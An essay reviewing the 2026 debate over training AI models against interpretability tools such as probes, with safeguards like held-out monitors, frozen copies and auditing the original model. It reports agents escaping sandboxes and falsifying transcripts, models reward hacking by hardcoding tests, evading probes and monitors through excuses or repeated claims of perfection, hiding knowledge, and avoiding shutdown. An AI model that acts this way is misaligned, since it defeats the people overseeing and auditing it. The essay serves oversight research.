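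AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

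These results raise the value of readings that a developer has kept out of training. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the chain of thought becomes a worse held-out check, and Kokotajlo's narrow version of the norm, which relies mainly on the chain of thought, protects less. Activations are the obvious replacement, and some evidence suggests they can serve as one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a large and varied set of statements that a model believes to be false. The strongest probes outperformed text-reading monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run on long tasks in which AI agents attempt sabotage. A developer who cares about deception might lose more by spoiling such a probe than by spoiling an NLA.

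However, investigators don't yet routinely use internals. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither the 91-page report by the evaluator METR nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the word "activation" or "interpretability". METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

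Even an accurate reading may not change a decision. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that few people would take a drastic step, such as withdrawing a model, because a deception probe had fired or a tool had decoded a sinister thought. They would want to see the model do something bad that they could understand. An audit that is less likely to change decisions is worth less, so weakening it does less harm. In the first example, the fall in detection from 80% to 30% lets through 50 more unsafe models per 1,000 if the developer acts on every flag, but 25 more if it acts on half of them.

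Redwood Research still sees uses for reading a model's internals. A reading that suggests misalignment can lead a developer to take more precautions, and it can support one explanation of bad behaviour over another. Most usefully, it can lead auditors to an input that makes the model misbehave openly, provided they don't search so hard that any model would look bad. This last kind of evidence can survive training on internals, because anyone can run the input and see what the model does, even if the tool that led the auditors to it has become unreliable. A clean reading gives auditors no such input to check, so its value depends entirely on the tool's reliability.

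## On what conditions do researchers accept training on internals?

A developer who trains on a model's internals and still wants to rely on clean readings needs some reason to think that at least one interpretability tool still works after the training. In 2026, researchers argued about how strong that reason has to be and who must provide it. They also proposed safeguards, and experiments have begun to show how well some of them work.

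### The argument for trying it

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues that researchers should find out whether training on internals would help, though he doesn't recommend that leading AI companies do it now. Some goals may be easier to specify through internals than through behaviour, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reasons and not only because it knows someone is watching. Since all training optimizes a proxy, he regards a special ban on this one as an "isolated demand for rigor".

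He also thinks some interventions don't need to be very robust, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a low loss. Suppose a model can learn to fit a set of bad medical answers in three ways: by becoming malicious in general, which takes 100 training steps; by giving bad advice only about medicine, which takes 120; or by becoming malicious in a way that gets around the developer's intervention, which takes 150. If the intervention blocks the first route, the model should learn the second before it reaches the third. If the second weren't available, it would eventually learn the third.

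Nanda reports that this worked to some extent in concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the directions of unwanted concepts from the activations during training. It also fits the results of preventative steering, which did very well on subtly harmful medical answers and less well on answers that were evil throughout, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Nanda expects the effect on audits to depend heavily on what the training targets. He speculates that using internals to improve a model's abilities would damage audits less than using them to make it safe. Teaching a model to write code with fewer needless error handlers should hardly affect a deception probe, while training against reward hacking might make deception in general harder to detect. If he is right, circuit breakers, LAT and preventative steering are among the riskier uses, because they act on concepts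 that auditors care about.

He worries more about refitting a probe during training, say every 100 steps. After training against one frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one that works. But a model trained against a long series of new probes is under pressure to have no representation that a probe can read. A commenter objected that a model that has moved a concept from one linear direction to another will probably do so again, and a new linear probe could still find it.

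The ETH and Tübingen study gives the commenter some support. Refitting the probe after every update changed the models' behaviour, which a fixed probe had failed to do, and new probes still worked afterwards. But the study's largest model had 14 billion parameters, and a longer run would apply more optimization pressure.

### The burden of proof

Several of Nanda's readers replied that the norm isn't arbitrary, because its purpose is to preserve a held-out detector. One of them also argued that AI companies have the burden of proof backwards. In this commenter's account, Anthropic originally trained against the chain of thought, and OpenAI had to write a paper to show that such training makes models hide their reasoning. If training against a detector of internals seemed to stop reward hacking, the commenter would expect a company to use the method by default, even without a second detector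 it could trust.

Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, which can fail separately. If linear probes fail, non-linear ones may still work, and if a probe for one concept fails, probes for others may be fine. He thought other researchers could easily test whether a company's method caused obfuscation, but would find it harder to persuade the company to stop, because they would also have to show that the method hadn't worked or had broken a tool that mattered. In February 2026, he didn't think internals had proved important for anything except probes that detect misuse.

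That last point has since weakened. Three months later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described how reading internals had helped audit Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic now treats monitors that read activations as urgent work. The commenter's prediction about companies is harder to assess, but companies do have the incentive. Reward hacking makes a product worse, so a company has a commercial reason to fix it, while losing an audit tool may cause no visible problem for a long time.

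### Goodfire's proposal

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from February 2026, sets out a plan to use interpretability to choose what a model learns from each training example. Suppose a developer trains a model on arithmetic written in pirate slang. The model gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the gradient g down with a sparse autoencoder, which gives each feature a direction v and an activation a. At each token, a feature's share of the update is

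share = a × (v · g)

and the method averages this over the text. If g is (0.6, 0.8), an arithmetic feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 2 has a share of 1.2. A pirate feature with direction (0, 1) and activation 1 has a share of 0.8. The developer would like to keep the first and discard the second.

Goodfire reports that simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns to express the concept another way. Similarly, when Grant and colleagues removed the gradient along the "evil" direction, an undefended model still became almost as evil as before. Goodfire's principle is therefore to give gradient descent an acceptable alternative rather than work against it, and it lists preventative steering among the methods that inspired its work. In the long run, it imagines using a language model with a written constitution to monitor each update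 and select which lessons to keep.

Critics reply that this is safe only if the developer can correctly interpret every component of the gradient. Otherwise, the training pressure shifts to the components nobody understands. Preventative steering offers some evidence for their view. At most about 8% of its effect on the gradient lies along the "evil" vector, and the rest lies in directions no one has interpreted. The method works anyway, but nobody knows what else it changes. Goodfire acknowledges that researchers have paid little attention to interpreting gradients and that its tools could become outdated as a model learns.

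Other commentators say the outcome depends on whether the feature the tool reads is more robust to training than the misbehaviour the developer wants to remove. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so training may well leave that behaviour in place and instead change the direction that a linear probe reads. A tool would be more likely to work if it read something the model couldn't disguise without impairing its own thinking. But few developers could show that their tool does this, and they would also have to know how robust a behaviour is before they tried to remove it.

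### Conditions for using a probe as a reward

A narrower dispute is over probes that affect only the reward, with no gradient passing through them. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that training with such a probe should work if the probe starts out accurate. If a good probe classifies 16 of 32 responses as honest, nearly all of those 16 will be, and training will mostly reinforce honesty. The post ranks four arrangements from worst to best: a gradient through the probe, a probe in the reward, a probe on a frozen copy, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires.

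*No, detached linear probes won't save us* (2026) replies that a probe in the reward only slows the evasion. It argues that even if only one response in 10,000 is a lie that the probe misses, reinforcement learning will find it. Anyone who disagrees, according to the post, would have to believe that a model without reinforcement learning could match the mathematical discoveries of today's models within 10,000 tries. The post adds that the encouraging experiments used very little reinforcement learning. Wong and colleagues' second study supports this criticism, since most of its longer runs with a plain probe penalty ended in reward hacking.

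The most detailed attempt to say when the practice is acceptable is *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review published in July 2026 by a member of Aether, a research group. It ends with four conditions. Reconstructed from its argument, they are roughly these:

1. Some measures of alignment that don't fail together with the one used in training remain available for checking.
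2. The pressure on the probe is indirect, preferably with the probe running on a frozen copy.
3. The penalties for triggering the probe and for departing from the original model are large enough.
4. The model can easily find an honest way to earn a high reward.

The review relies most on *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), in which Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by hardcoding the answer to a visible test. Some models learned to evade a deception probe through what they wrote, for example by presenting hardcoding as a sensible engineering decision or by admitting to it after submitting the code.

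Larger penalties made training much more likely to produce an honest model. The second penalty, usually called a KL penalty, averages log(p/p₀) over the model's responses, where p is the probability of a response under the model in training and p₀ is its probability under the original model. Suppose the original model would write a long-winded excuse for cheating in one of 10,000 responses. If training raises this to half of responses, log(p/p₀) is 8.5. For an honest attempt whose probability rises from 20% to 50%, it is 0.9. The penalty therefore penalizes elaborate evasion much more than honest attempts. With both penalties high enough, the honest models passed their tests as often as models that had no incentive to cheat.

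The fourth condition explains some results that seem to conflict. In Prasad and colleagues' work, a model that didn't know a fact could always say so, and the hallucination probes held up well. Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe failed to flag, so there was no honest way to earn the reward. The models learned to evade the probe. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so training had changed the activations themselves.

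This condition is close to Nanda's point about easy alternatives and Goodfire's point about not fighting gradient descent. It is also the hardest to guarantee where it matters most, because cheating may be the only way to earn the reward on tasks that a model can't do honestly, and developers are always training models on tasks at the edge of the models' ability.

### Keeping some tools for checking

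Most people in the debate accept holding some interpretability tools out of training as a safeguard. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and testing with tools that need more, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. A training tool has to run on every example, while a test needs to run only once before release. But Goodfire notes that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent information, so they may fail together.

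*Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, another Aether study from July 2026, tested whether held-out tools keep working. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the hardcoding tasks and penalized it using one of several monitors, which were either linear probes or language models that read its text. One language model was weak (Claude Haiku 3) and the other was strong (DeepSeek's chat model). The researchers then checked how well the remaining monitors could still distinguish hacks from honest answers. On average, penalizing the model with a probe made all the language-model monitors considerably worse at this, and penalizing it with the weak language model made the probes worse.

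In one run, the model learned to evade the weak monitor by repeating hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The probes could no longer distinguish hacks from honest code. The strong monitor still rated the hacks as suspicious, but it also rated honest answers as more suspicious than before, because they contained the same claims of perfection. The gap between its average scores for hacks and honest answers shrank from 3.75 standard deviations to 1.25, and its AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.810.

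By contrast, penalizing the model with the strong monitor seemed to make most other monitors more accurate. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also suggests that training against strong and varied measures may be safer. This is a problem for Goodfire's division of labour, because the safest tools to train against may be the ones a developer most wants to keep for testing. But the Aether study used one model and one kind of task, and many of its estimates are very uncertain.

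A developer can also check the held-out tools several times during training to catch a decline early. But if staff change the training whenever a reading looks bad, they start to fit the model to those tools. Another participant in the discussion of *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* proposes a gentler use of such warnings. When a reward-hacking detector's readings start to rise, the developer stops the run, finds and fixes the tasks the model is exploiting, and restarts from before the problem began. The model is never rewarded for fooling the detector, though a hack that the detector misses would still survive.

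### Frozen copies and refitted probes

Running a probe on a frozen copy of the model protects the probe's score from changes in the trained model's activations, but not in its text. The probes in the Aether study all ran on a frozen copy, so their decline came entirely from changes in the trained model's text. A frozen copy is also of limited use in an audit, because it shows how the copy represents the trained model's text. If the trained model has a plan that doesn't affect its text, a probe on the frozen copy can't detect it.

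Refitting probes after training deals with changed activations, but only if the probes are fitted to the right examples. In one of Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, training without any probe penalty lowered the AUC of general deception probes on hardcoded answers from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, which made some of them worse than guessing. Refitting the general probes after training did not fix this, but a new probe fitted to examples of hardcoding had an AUC of 1.00.

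The information was therefore still there, but the model no longer seemed to represent hardcoding as a kind of deception. The share of its responses that called hardcoding acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. An auditor can fit a probe to misbehaviour they already know to look for, but they can't count on refitting to restore a general deception probe's ability to reveal misbehaviour they didn't expect.

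### Training last and keeping the original

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes a stricter procedure, in which the developer trains on internals once, after all other training, and never trains the model for capability again. The developer evaluates the version that existed before this step, trusts the new version no more than the old one, and makes both equally available to the public.

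The procedure avoids the repeated rounds of selection that make undetected behaviour more common. It also avoids later fine-tuning, which can undo rerouting. A company can still improve its model by continuing to train the untouched version and applying the safety step again to each release. For rerouting, that step takes little computation.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* instead favors training on internals closer to the beginning, because good motives learned early may last and a smarter model may be harder to correct. A commenter preferred to wait, because a held-out tool becomes less informative as models learn to get around it, and a developer may as well train on it once it is no longer useful as a test. Nobody has compared the two orders in an experiment on a large model. Until someone does, training on internals last has a practical advantage, since it leaves a version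 of the model to audit.

That audit can show whether the model was deceptive before the safety step, but it can't detect problems the step introduced. It can therefore replace an audit of the final model only if the step is very unlikely to make the model worse. It is more useful when the final model is audited too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that most of the methods they tested for removing dangerous cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide it instead, which an auditor could easily miss without the original model.

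*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* suggests deploying the old and new versions of a model together on high-stakes work, so that the old one can reveal bad intentions that the new one might conceal. The company would have to shut down both if the old one misbehaved. The author doubts that companies would do this, and so doubts the whole idea.

### Applying the safeguards to the three methods

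Most of this debate is about probes, but the same safeguards can be applied to rerouting, LAT and preventative steering. The last row adds disclosure, which lets outside auditors choose tools that the developer hasn't trained on.

| Safeguard | Rerouting | LAT | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold some tools out | Probes for deception, and readings from layers before the rerouted ones | Probes, and kinds of perturbation not used in training | Tests of behaviour in varied contexts; the trait's own vector no longer counts |
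| Read from a frozen copy | Can detect harmful text, but not what the rerouted model is processing | Little benefit, since no detector affects the loss | Can measure the trait in the model's answers, but not in its activations |
| Refit probes afterwards | Necessary for harmful content; the new probe may detect only the general topic | Advisable; a recomputed refusal direction still works | Difficult if the finished model rarely shows the trait |
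| Train on internals last | Easy, and protects the defence from later fine-tuning | Easy, though it may come too late for a deceptive model | Possible only if the steered fine-tuning is the final stage |
| Keep and audit the original | Works well: the two models differ only in the safety step | Works well, for the same reason | Needs a second model, fine-tuned on the same data without the vector |
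| Disclose the training | Layers and harmful text used | Layers, size of perturbations and target behaviours | Vector, layers, intensity and fine-tuning data |

Preventative steering fits the safeguards worst because it happens while the model is learning something else. The version from before fine-tuning was not trained on the data that teach the trait, so auditing it can't show what the model learned from them. A second model trained without the vector would show what the data teach, but it would probably have more of the trait than the steered model. A developer could instead use inoculation prompting, which at least keeps the persona vector out of training.

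Rerouting is easy to apply last and to compare with the original model, but its loss acts directly on the activations, so it goes against the literature review's preference for indirect pressure even though it doesn't train against a detector. An audit for deception could reasonably rely on the original model and on deception probes checked against known cases. An audit for dangerous knowledge has less to rely on, because the original model is already expected to have the knowledge and rerouting may only have hidden it.

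### What the developers have said

Anthropic has published the most about reading internals. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first model report to include evaluations using mechanistic interpretability tools. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company also monitored training. According to *Section 4b*, a set of independent notes on that model's system card, an automated system sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and looked for features associated with reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being tested. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in both training and deployment.

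A company that monitors a model's internals during training can easily go on to train on the readings. When a feature for deception becomes active, staff can repair the training task, discard the transcript or penalize the model. Repairing the task puts the least optimization pressure on the monitoring tool, and penalizing the model puts the most. An outside auditor would need to know which option the company chose.

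OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, offers a possible route for such disclosures. OpenAI is giving four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a secure place on its premises to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors there could ask which readings had influenced training without OpenAI having to publish details that might help attackers.

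Nanda has said that his team at Google DeepMind is interested in using internals in training, partly for safety. In February 2026 he said he didn't know whether using them to train leading models would do more good than harm, and that he would be very surprised if it happened soon.

None of these statements commits a company to keeping any reading of internals out of training, or to telling outsiders if it stops doing so. Nanda's expectation rested mainly on how awkward it would be to change the complex systems companies use to train their largest models. When a commenter asked why putting a probe in the reward would need complicated changes, Nanda conceded it would be only "fairly annoying", though he still expected companies to avoid the extra complexity unless the gains were large. A later reply estimated that the engineering would take a few days at most.
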